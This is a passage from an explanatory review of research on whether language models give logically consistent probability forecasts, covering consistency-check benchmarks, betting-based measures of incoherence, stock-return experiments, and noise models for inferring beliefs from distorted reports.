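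"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants, drawing most of the questions from an existing dataset called Autocast. It took the median of several answers to reduce noise. It scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it was above 0.2. For a question and its negation, a strong violation means the two probabilities sum to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo had strong violations on 53% of these pairs and GPT-4 on 11%. For reworded questions, the figures were 31% and 13%. For quantities that can only move one way, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest, they were 42% and 16%.

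GPT-4 improved much less on a check of Bayes' rule, which requires that P(*A*|*B*) × P(*B*) = P(*B*|*A*) × P(*A*). It had strong violations in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Fluri and colleagues suggest that models may keep failing complex checks even as they improve. However, their score for this check is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counts as strong, and the 59% can't be compared with the 11% for negation.

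They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and then answer both together. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for the negation rule, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for rewording and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. The samples are small, but a model can evidently learn to make its probabilities for a question and its opposite add up to 100% without its other answers becoming more coherent.

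### Generating related questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into an automated benchmark. They took 242 base questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, websites where people forecast public events, and had GPT-4o draft others from news articles published in July and August 2024. Articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them would too often be "yes". GPT-4o therefore also wrote variants with some details changed, such as Ford in place of Tesla. This process produced 2,621 questions from the news, and the researchers used 1,000 of them to measure accuracy. All the events took place after the tested models' training data ended.

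GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. It negated each base question and combined pairs of base questions to ask whether both events would happen, whether either would, or whether one would happen given the other. Random pairs can produce absurd questions, such as one about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest, so a language model rated 2,000 possible combinations for relevance and the researchers kept the top 200 for each check. A model also rejected sets whose questions did not have the intended logical relation. The forecaster answered each question in a separate query, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

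### The ten checks

Here p(*A*) is the stated probability of *A*. Three of the checks each compare two statements. *Negation* requires p(*A*) and p(not *A*) to sum to 1, *Paraphrase* requires two wordings of a question to get the same probability, and *Consequence* requires p(*A*) to be no higher than p(*B*) when *A* implies *B*.

Four checks deal with combinations of two events:

- *And*: p(*A* and *B*) is no higher than p(*A*) or p(*B*), and no lower than p(*A*) + p(*B*) − 1.
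- *Or*: p(*A* or *B*) is no lower than p(*A*) or p(*B*), and no higher than their sum.
- *AndOr*: p(*A*) + p(*B*) = p(*A* or *B*) + p(*A* and *B*).
- *But*: p(*A* or *B*) = p(*A*) + p(*B* but not *A*).

The last three checks involve conditional probabilities. *Cond* requires p(*A*) × p(*B* given *A*) to equal p(*A* and *B*), and *CondCond* extends this rule to three events. *ExpEvidence* requires p(*A*) to equal the average of p(*A* given *B*) and p(*A* given not *B*), weighted by p(*B*) and p(not *B*).

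As an example of *Cond*, suppose a model's stated probability is 50% that a bill will pass this year, and 40% that a court will suspend it if it passes. Its stated probability that both happen should then be 20%, so an answer of 30% would violate the rule.

### Two measures of a violation

Like Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues measure a violation by the profit it offers a bettor, but they keep the profit finite by letting the price move as the bettor trades instead of limiting the total stake. They imagine a market on each question that opens at the model's stated probability. A bettor who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* receives ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it doesn't. One of these amounts is always negative, so a single market offers no sure profit.

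Suppose the model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The second answer implies 0.4 for the event. The trader moves both markets to prices that imply the same probability *q* for the event, and the total gain is

ln(*q*/0.5) + ln(*q*/0.4) if the event happens

ln((1 − *q*)/0.5) + ln((1 − *q*)/0.6) if it doesn't

A higher *q* raises the first gain and lowers the second, so the guaranteed gain is largest when the two are equal. That happens at *q* ≈ 0.449, where the trader makes about $0.01 either way. More generally, if two answers imply probabilities *x* and *y* for the same event, the guaranteed profit is

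−2 ln(√(*xy*) + √((1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)))

Paleka and colleagues derive a formula of the same form for *Cond*, where *x* is the product of the first two answers and *y* is the direct answer. In the court example, *x* is 0.2 and *y* is 0.3, so the profit is about 0.013.

A profit of 0.01 or more counts as a failure, so answers of 0.5 and 0.6 just fail. Two answers of 0.6 give a profit of 0.041. The same gap gives a larger profit near 0 or 1, where it is a larger change in the odds. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but the profit is 0.057, more than five times the profit for 0.5 and 0.6.

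The second measure, which they call *frequentist*, compares the model with an imaginary forecaster that has a coherent world model but can consult it only by sampling. For each question, this forecaster simulates the future 400 times and reports how often the event occurred. Its answers to related questions will disagree slightly by chance. For negation, the measure is

|p(*A*) + p(not *A*) − 1| / √(p(*A*)(1 − p(*A*)) + p(not *A*)(1 − p(not *A*)))

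with a small constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. Dividing the result by 0.05, which is 1/√400, gives the gap in standard deviations. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 2.9. The limit is 2.58, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time.

This measure treats each answer as a belief plus unbiased random error. On that assumption, a model that fails either lacks coherent beliefs or reports them with more noise than the measure allows. The second possibility remains open because Paleka and colleagues chose the tolerance of 400 samples themselves and left estimating any particular model's noise to later work.

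### How the 2024 models scored

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They ran most of them both with and without written reasoning before the answer, for a total of 15 forecasters. Each answered 500 sets of questions per check, except o1-preview, which answered 50 because of its cost. The table shows how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed under the betting measure, and how the average violation correlates with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

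| Check | o1-mini failures, market questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
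| Cond | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Under the frequentist measure, the correlations for all checks together are higher, at 0.85 on the market questions and 0.66 on the news questions. *Cond* again does well, with 0.87 and 0.69, while *ExpEvidence* drops from 0.77 to 0.06. The paper's introduction says that consistency correlates positively with accuracy, which is true of all checks together but not of every check. The correlations are based on at most 15 forecasters, and fewer after the researchers left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Several of the forecasters are the same model used in two ways. With so few forecasters, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance.

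The first two rows show that rewording a question made o1-mini's answers inconsistent about as often as negating it did. The failure rates are comparable because *Negation* and *Paraphrase* use the same formula for the profit. o1-mini's failures on negation are therefore weak evidence of any special trouble with the word "not". GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, failed *Negation* 43% of the time on the news questions and *Paraphrase* only 27%.

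### Why some checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes *Negation*, *Paraphrase* and *ExpEvidence*. It also passes *Consequence*, *And*, *Or* and *AndOr*, and fails only *But*, *Cond* and *CondCond*. It fails *Cond* because the probability of both events should be 50% of 50%, or 25%, but it answers 50%. The three checks it fails have the highest correlations with accuracy in the table for the news questions.

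A milder pull toward 50%, like the straight line in Case 1, would have a similar effect. The *But* check can detect this pull, unlike *Negation*, because it compares one report with the sum of two, which includes the line's upward shift, *a*, twice. If a model's beliefs are good, the pull also makes its forecasts less accurate, so forecasters that hedge more would be both less consistent and less accurate. GPT-4o-mini's results on the news questions fit this account. It failed *Cond* 88% of the time, *CondCond* 85% and *But* 75%, and no other check more than 43%.

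The study didn't test this explanation, and the correlation of only 0.20 for *But* on the market questions counts against it. Another possible reason that *Cond* and *CondCond* correlate with accuracy is that passing them requires judging how one event bears on another, a skill that good forecasting also requires. Both checks also involve the probability of several events happening together, which is often low, and the betting measure is most sensitive at low probabilities.

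### Faulty questions and noise

Some violations may be caused by flawed questions. If the second question isn't exactly the negation of the first, a sensible forecaster's answers needn't sum to 1. Fluri and colleagues checked their generated questions by hand but thought they might have missed some bad ones. Paleka and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the related questions and to verify them, so the verification may have missed errors made in the writing. They say that only the newest models of the time could write detailed criteria that matched a combined event.

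One of their examples shows how errors can get into the checks. A question is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its detailed criteria count a landing up to the end of December 2030. A negation based on the title and another based on the criteria would differ by a year. A forecaster that read both questions carefully would look inconsistent, while one that skimmed the titles might pass.

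Faulty questions are unlikely to explain all the failures, because forecasters did very differently on the same sets. If a flawed pair made every forecaster fail, flawed pairs could account for at most 27 percentage points of o1-mini's 53% failure rate on news paraphrases, since GPT-4o-mini failed only 27%. This limit is rough, because a flaw might make one forecaster fail and not another. A human audit of a random sample of failed sets would be more informative than further analysis of the scores.

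Randomness is another possible explanation. To measure it, Fluri and colleagues asked the models exactly the same question four times. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with reworded questions. They tested older models and used medians of several answers, so this result may not carry over to o1-mini.

### Newer forecasters

All of these scores are now out of date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the forecasting accuracy of several AI systems is now statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records.

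Paleka and colleagues also released a set of 3,000 checks that researchers can run on new models, built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its average violation was 0.029 on the betting measure and 0.172 on the frequentist one. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran the same checks on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2025, before training it to forecast. Its averages were almost identical, at 0.031 and 0.172, but the two models differed on individual checks. On the betting measure, Qwen3-8B was worse than GPT-4o on *Paraphrase* (0.030 against 0.014) and better on *But* (0.040 against 0.050) and *CondCond* (0.036 against 0.044).

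Evidence on stronger forecasters comes from different questions and measures. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches, as the starting point for a method of correcting forecasts. On pairs of an event and its negation, the model's mean squared error was 0.047, which corresponds to probabilities whose sum misses 1 by about 22 percentage points. For comparison, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 would score 0.01. On sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the error was 0.224, or about 47 points. A pull toward 50% would produce larger errors on such sets, but so would ordinary noise, which builds up as the number of answers grows.

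*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) lists some striking examples of inconsistent forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to low reasoning, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that a non-Democrat would. It gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

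Newer models show the same link between consistency and accuracy. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, compared nine forecasting agents and found that the most consistent, built on Claude Opus 5, was also the most accurate. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy in a betting test of 15 models.

### From consistent forecasters to a model's beliefs

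FutureSearch argues that we should expect this link because forecasts that are consistent but wrong have to describe a coherent world that isn't ours. Each forecast must be defensible on its own, and all of them must be wrong in a coordinated direction, which takes effort. This is a good reason to use consistency when ranking forecasters, but a less convincing reason to use it to infer what a model believes. A model playing a role, as in Case 3, can easily coordinate its answers in this way. A model that learned from slanted sources could also describe the wrong world sincerely, in which case its answers would be false but would still report its beliefs.

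The correlations also compare averages across models, so they don't show that a more consistent model is more accurate on the questions where it is consistent, let alone that its answer to any one question matches its belief. Paleka and colleagues describe a way to score consistency around a single question, which would allow a comparison with that question's Brier score, but they report no results from it.

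Much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy could arise because more capable models do better at both. Paleka and colleagues found that the forecasters' Brier scores also correlated with their error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. That correlation was 0.55 on the market questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency under the betting measure. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, accuracy did not reliably improve. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) warns that apparent gains in coherence among larger models came at least partly from models becoming "more confidently degenerate", and that its measure of how far a bettor could exploit them can't distinguish this from a real gain in coherence.

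Suppose two models both give 70% to an event and 30% to its negation, but the first believes 70% while the second believes 90% and moves every answer halfway to 50%. They pass *Negation* equally well and get the same Brier score on this event. An evaluator could use *But* to tell them apart if the second model treats all questions alike. Under the straight line of Case 1, report = *a* + *b* × belief, the sum of the two reports on one side of the *But* rule exceeds the single report on the other by *a*. The sum of the reports for an event and its negation then gives *b*, as before. An evaluator could estimate both numbers by averaging over many sets of questions. The published scores can't be used for this because they record the size of each violation but not its direction, but Paleka and colleagues also released the individual forecasts.

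## Guaranteed betting profits against forecasts of stock returns

The checks on public events each compare a few answers at a time. Andrews and Sarkar instead asked about every event they could build from a small set of outcomes, then searched for the best combination of bets against all the answers together. Their questions concern stock returns, so the relations between events follow from simple arithmetic. A badly written question is therefore much less likely to be mistaken for incoherence than in a set of questions about elections or Mars landings.

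Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days at random between 15 August and 23 December 2025, and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, the prompt listed the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. The returns were divided by their standard deviation, so a value of −1 means a fall of one standard deviation. The model then gave the probability, to four decimal places, that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked.

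Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. All but 19,600 came from GPT-OSS-120B. OpenAI released this open-weight model ten days before the period began, so it can't have learned the outcomes in training.

### Fourteen events from four ranges

The experiment divides the next day's return into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. A question can cover one, two or three of these ranges, which gives 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one.

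Testing a model's four answers together can reveal incoherence that testing them in twos and threes would miss. Suppose the model gives 30% to each of the four ranges. Any three of these answers are coherent, since they add up to 90% and leave 10% for the fourth range, but all four add up to 120%. A bettor who bets a quarter of a unit against each range collects 0.30 in total, pays out 0.25 on the range that occurs, and keeps 0.05.

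One set of answers, which Andrews and Sarkar chose because it was particularly incoherent, included these three:

- 0.4000 for a return from −1 to 0
- 0.3833 for a return from 0 to 1
- 0.8167 for a return from −1 to 1

The first two probabilities should add up to the third, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor therefore buys the first two bets and sells the third, with a stake of 1/3 on each. Buying costs (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 ≈ 0.2611, and selling brings in 0.8167/3 ≈ 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays 1/3, which covers what the bettor owes on the bet they sold. If it lands anywhere else, none of the bets pays. The bettor keeps 0.0111 either way, and no other combination of bets on the 14 events guarantees more.

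Moving each of the three answers by 0.0111 would make them consistent, but the bets don't show which answer was wrong. To four decimal places, the answers are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 returns, so the model may have counted how many past returns fell in each range. If so, it miscounted at least once, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. The incoherence would then come from a counting error in at least one of three separate sessions, and calling it a conflict between the model's opinions about the stock would be misleading.

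### Differences between the models

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on 6. Rounding to four decimals can produce a profit of at most 0.00005, too little to explain these figures.

Mistral Small 3.2, a small open-weight model, was the least coherent, with a mean profit of 0.199. The profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, so at least one of Mistral's 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points, on average, to make them coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure is 0.2 points. Much newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell between these two. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasons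 under those settings.

The models differed much less in accuracy than in profit, with Brier scores ranging only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. The scores were close largely because the next day's return is so hard to predict. If daily returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on the 14 events, and it is hard to do much better. The Brier score also squares errors, so an answer 20 percentage points from the true probability adds only 0.04 to its own expected score, and averaging over 14 answers dilutes that further.

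The two rankings still agreed closely, with the rank correlation of 0.91 mentioned earlier. Some agreement is inevitable because incoherence always reduces accuracy. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set with a better Brier score whatever happens. When nobody can predict the outcomes well, this loss of accuracy may account for much of the difference between models. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the coherent models have better beliefs about stocks. Some of the newer models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy.

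### Questions that link stocks or days

In another experiment, Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks in the same prompt. They asked the 14 questions about each stock and also asked about all 16 combinations of a range for one stock and a range for the other. Adding these joint questions raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the original experiment. Even the answers about a single stock were less coherent when the prompt also contained the other stock's returns.

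Questions that linked several days also raised the profit, for periods of up to four days. Answers about the next day alone were more coherent when the prompt's introduction mentioned a three-day period than when it mentioned a two-day period, even though the questions were the same.

Adding questions can never lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about single ranges and four about combinations. In the "linked" sets for two stocks, the four combinations together made up one range. For example, the chance that stock A falls below −1 must equal the sum of the chances that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. In the "dispersed" sets, the combinations belonged to different ranges, so their probabilities didn't have to add up to a particular total. The profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets for two stocks,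 and a similar comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.0021. The rise in profit therefore doesn't come only from asking more questions, because the model also has more trouble when its answers must satisfy more relations.

The same method works for events whose outcomes are not yet known. When the questions concerned a single trading day two, five or ten years later, GPT-OSS-120B's mean profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the original figure.

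### Irrelevant remarks, headlines and instructions

Andrews and Sarkar next kept the 14 questions fixed and changed the rest of the prompt, again using only GPT-OSS-120B. In one group of experiments, they added a note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of these notes, including one saying that the person had had coffee that morning and another saying that their phone battery was at 70%, made the answers significantly less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and from a note in which the person claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Such irrelevant details could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold.

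A small shift in the answers is enough to produce such a rise. Suppose the gut feeling pulls every answer one twentieth of the way toward 70%. This is a case of the straight-line distortion described earlier, with

report = 0.035 + 0.95 × belief

A belief of 34% becomes a report of 35.8%, a change nobody would notice. But the reports for the four ranges add up to 0.95 + 4 × 0.035 = 1.09, so betting against all four guarantees a profit of 0.09/4 ≈ 0.022, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual profit. The person's guess is the same whichever event the question is about, so a model that leans toward it will raise its answers for both an event and its negation.

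The profit measures only the incoherent part of a remark's effect. If the optimistic note also made the model give more weight to gains in every session, as in Case 3, the profit wouldn't change. Andrews and Sarkar point out that optimism about a stock might be informative. But a forecaster who treated it that way should change all the related probabilities together, which would keep the answers coherent.

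Relevant information had mixed effects. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a real news headline about it raised the profit a lot, perhaps because the model weighted the headline differently depending on which range the question mentioned. But the profit fell when the prompt stated how many of the 60 returns were in each range. It rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count the returns itself, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment. Both results would make sense if miscounting caused much of the incoherence, although the sharp rise could also have come from the model adjusting its estimates differently in each session.

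### How much randomness explains

Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B most questions five times, and it gave the same answer all five times to 95% of them. Averaging the five answers before calculating the profit reduced the profit only modestly. They conclude that randomness is not the main source of the incoherence.

This is plausible, but the evidence is less decisive than it looks. Each stock-day has 14 answers, and one bad answer is enough for a profit. If the 5% of answers that varied were spread randomly, about half of the stock-days would contain at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). That is about the same as the share of stock-days with profits of 0.001 or more.

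Averaging is also a poor test for rare slips. Suppose an answer is wrong by six points in one run out of five, and that this produces a profit of 0.02 only in that run. The mean profit is 0.004. Averaging the answers first shrinks the error to 1.2 points, but the averaged answer still produces a profit of 0.004. Calculating the profit from only those questions whose five answers agreed would be more informative, because any remaining profit could not come from variation between runs.

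### Asking all fourteen questions at once

In all the experiments so far, the model saw one question per session. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, in random order, the incoherence fell to about the size of a rounding error.

The result shows that GPT-OSS-120B can produce a coherent set of forecasts. Once a model has probabilities for the four ranges that sum to 1, it can get the other ten answers by addition. The result doesn't show what determines those four probabilities.

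One possibility is that the model forms a single view of the stock when it sees all the questions together, and all 14 answers report that view. The answers from separate sessions would then be noisy or distorted reports of the same view. The other possibility is that the model starts with whatever number comes first and makes the rest fit, either in its reasoning or while writing the list. The answers would then be coherent because the model applies the rule that probabilities must add up, which it could do just as well starting from a number in a remark about a phone battery.

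In two further experiments, asking about an event and its negation together made the answers more coherent than asking about one event at a time, but asking about two more loosely related events, such as two overlapping ranges, made them less coherent. If a second question only encouraged the model to think about the stock as a whole, both kinds of pair should have helped. The results fit the second reading somewhat better, because the probabilities of an event and its negation must obviously sum to 1, and the other pairs have no such obvious sum. But two questions are far from the full set, so this is only weak evidence.

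A better test would be to vary the order of the questions. The four underlying probabilities should depend on which events come first in the list if the model makes later answers fit earlier ones, but not if it has a single view. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled the order each time, so their data may already be enough to check this. Comparing the two formats would also help. If the separate answers equal those in the full list apart from occasional errors, both probably come from the same calculation.

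Even a positive result would concern only the model's responses, which, as Andrews and Sarkar caution, may not correspond to its beliefs.

### Separate chats and a single dialogue

*From Prompts to Posteriors* compared asking models questions about public events in separate chats with asking them in a single dialogue. Of the 30 sets of questions, ten asked about an event and its negation, ten about the same event in different words, and ten about six thresholds in order, as in the earlier Donbas example. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B.

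When each question had a separate chat, violations occurred in more than half of the sets for almost every model and kind of question. When one dialogue contained all the questions in a set, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set out of 30 for Gemma. The higher rates are partly due to strict scoring, which counts a difference of one percentage point or any pair of thresholds out of order as a violation. At least one pair also wrongly treats courts "blocking" a set of postal voting rules as the same event as courts "striking them down", although a court can block rules only temporarily. But strict scoring and faulty pairs affect both conditions, so the fall within a dialogue is probably real.

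The paper concludes that models have learned the rules of probability but lack a common representation that persists from one chat to the next. The first claim is convincing. The second is harder to judge because the single dialogue kept each earlier question and answer in the conversation, so the model could have produced its next answer by subtracting the last one from 100%.

In separate chats, for example, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance that it would not. The first question in a dialogue is the same input as the only question in a chat, so Gemini might give the same answer to it. If it began with 35%, it would have to answer 65% to the second question to be coherent. If the negative question came first and Gemini answered 88%, the coherent second answer would be 12%. Both dialogues would pass the test, but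 an evaluator would infer that Gemini believed the chance of a blockade or quarantine was 35% from one and 12% from the other. Running each dialogue in both orders would show whether this happens.

Coherence within a dialogue may still be what a user needs. *From Prompts to Posteriors* treats it as sufficient for studying how a model revises its probabilities within one conversation. Coherence across separate sessions is stronger evidence for identifying a model's beliefs.

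### A model that answers only with probabilities

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a different result. Besides Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers appeared in the first section, they tested Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe. Jev is a "typed-decision" model, which means it takes a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question and returns probabilities instead of text. They asked ten questions for each of the same 160 three-label items, first in separate requests and then together in one request.

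The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about half as much as for Qwen's written probabilities. With all ten questions in one request, the average difference was again 0.064, and the answers changed no more than they did when Li and colleagues sent the same separate requests twice.

So the gain from asking everything at once doesn't extend to every system. Jev may process the questions in a request independently. Its design isn't public, so this is a guess, but it would explain why the other questions had no measurable effect. GPT-OSS-120B can reason about all 14 questions before it answers, and it has access to the earlier numbers as it writes each new one.

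Jev's results also show that a model's probabilities can sum to 1 and still differ from the ones it gives for the same labels in another question format. When Jev has to choose among the three labels, its probabilities always sum to 1. When it gets a separate yes-or-no question for each label, they sum to 1.14 on average. Even after the yes-or-no probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the two formats differ by 0.096 per label. Both sets are then coherent, and nothing in the numbers indicates which is closer to a belief.

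A straight-line correction has a similar problem. The formulas from Case 1 need the sum of the reports for an event and its negation, and Li and colleagues worded the negation in two ways. The sum averages 1.054 with "not X" and 1.004 with "either Y or Z", which describes the same event. Combined with the three-label sum of 1.141, the first wording gives *a* = 0.087 and *b* = 0.88, while the second gives *a* = 0.137 and *b* = 0.73. A report of 60% would then mean a belief of 58% or 63%, depending on the wording used to estimate the line. The estimates differ because Jev's reports depend on the form of the question as well as on the event, and Case 1 does not allow this.

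### Tests on other subjects

The incoherence that Andrews and Sarkar found across sessions also occurs outside forecasts of stock returns. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested confidence in answers to factual questions. Their benchmark, CoherenceBench, compares several ways of measuring confidence, mostly on a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen. In one test, the model answered the same question 16 times and then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. At most one of the different answers can be right, so the probabilities should sum to no more than 1. On average, the sum was off by about 5, because the model was nearly certain of almost everything it had written.

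The paper's best-known figure comes from another measure of confidence, the share of the 16 answers that agree with each other. The paper applies this measure to two-step questions, such as who wrote a book and then where that person was born. A model should be at least as confident when it already knows the author as when it has to work out both steps, but in 31% of cases it was less confident.

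Matta and colleagues explain that such a violation shows only that the model's beliefs are incoherent, the measure misreports them, or both. They propose attributing it to the beliefs only when the measure passes separate tests of faithfulness, such as giving the same result when a question is reworded. Agreement among 16 answers failed that test, changing by an average of 0.163 between two wordings of a question. By that rule, the 31% doesn't establish that the beliefs are incoherent, although Matta and colleagues describe the violations as failures of the model. Chance also produces some violations. If the model were equally confident in both cases, two samples of 16 answers would still often differ, and about half of those differences would go the wrong way.

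Some newer models come close to coherence even in separate sessions. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of records, such as the past accuracy of several news sources and their current reports on whether a factory will close. Each model then answered related questions in separate calls. In one item, the correct probability that a particular newspaper is a careful source is 0.258. The chance of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

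0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own other probabilities. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models had larger gaps, and repeating some of the questions in three wordings showed that the causes differed. In log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 points near 50%, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. But GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording. After a correction for this variation, the gap was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gap much more than Gemini's.

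The second reading of the full-list result can't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's coherence, because no call contained answers from other calls. When the records state every number, correct calculation could also explain coherence. Each question has one correct answer, so a model that always calculates correctly will be coherent without having any prior opinion about the factory. Every model's average gap was close to zero on the simplest items of this kind.

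The items that describe the evidence in words are more informative. A prompt might say that a fault is "rare" or that a careful source is "almost always correct", and the model has to supply the numbers in each call. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap on these items was between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the type of record, which is at most about four percentage points near 50%. For the answers to agree this closely, the separate calls must be turning the same words into nearly the same numbers. A stable belief about how often "rare" things happen would produce this agreement, but so would a habit of writing 5% whenever a prompt contains the word.

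## Models of judgment in which noise and bias distort coherent probabilities

People's probability judgments are often incoherent too. In an experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. Many people ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". A common explanation is that people use rules of thumb, such as how well Linda fits a stereotype, instead of reasoning with probabilities. Some psychologists argue instead that people have coherent beliefs but consult them through an imperfect process that distorts their answers predictably. If language models worked like this, an evaluator could infer their beliefs from the pattern of incoherence.

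### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, imagine someone who estimates the chance of rain by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. The person misreads each day with a small probability *d*, taking a rainy day for a dry one or a dry day for a rainy one. Let *p* be the proportion of remembered days that were rainy, which stands for the person's belief. On average the person correctly counts a share (1 − *d*)*p* of the days as rainy and wrongly counts another *d*(1 − *p*), so

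expected report = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

The expected report is the average over many repetitions of the question. With *d* = 0.1, a belief of 30% gives an average report of 34%, and a belief of 90% gives 82%. The errors don't cancel out, because when rain is rare there are more dry days to misread as rainy than rainy days to misread as dry.

This is the straight line of Case 1 with *a* = *d* and *b* = 1 − 2*d*, and *d* = 0.1 gives the line in the earlier table. The noise model has one unknown instead of two because the reports for an event and its negation must also sum to 1 on average.

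### Combinations that cancel the bias

The table shows one person's beliefs about tomorrow's weather and their expected reports. The third column uses *d* = 0.1 for every event. The last column, which we need later, uses *d* = 0.15 for events that combine rain and wind.

| Event | Belief | Same noise for all | More noise for combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Wind | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
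| Rain and wind | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Rain or wind | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Rain but no wind | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Wind but no rain | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Probability theory requires P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A* and *B*) − P(*A* or *B*) to equal zero. All four reports in the third column are biased, but 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.58 is still zero. Each report contains one *d*, so the two that are added cancel the two that are subtracted.

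Other combinations leave some bias behind. The reports for "rain" and "wind but no rain" should add up to the report for "rain or wind", but they exceed it by 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.10, which is *d*. This is the *But* check from the forecasting benchmark. If we add the reports for "rain but no wind", "wind but no rain" and "rain and wind", then subtract the report for "rain or wind", the remainder is 0.20, or 2*d*. An evaluator who accepts this model of judgment can therefore calculate *d* and recover each belief as (report − *d*)/(1 − 2*d*).

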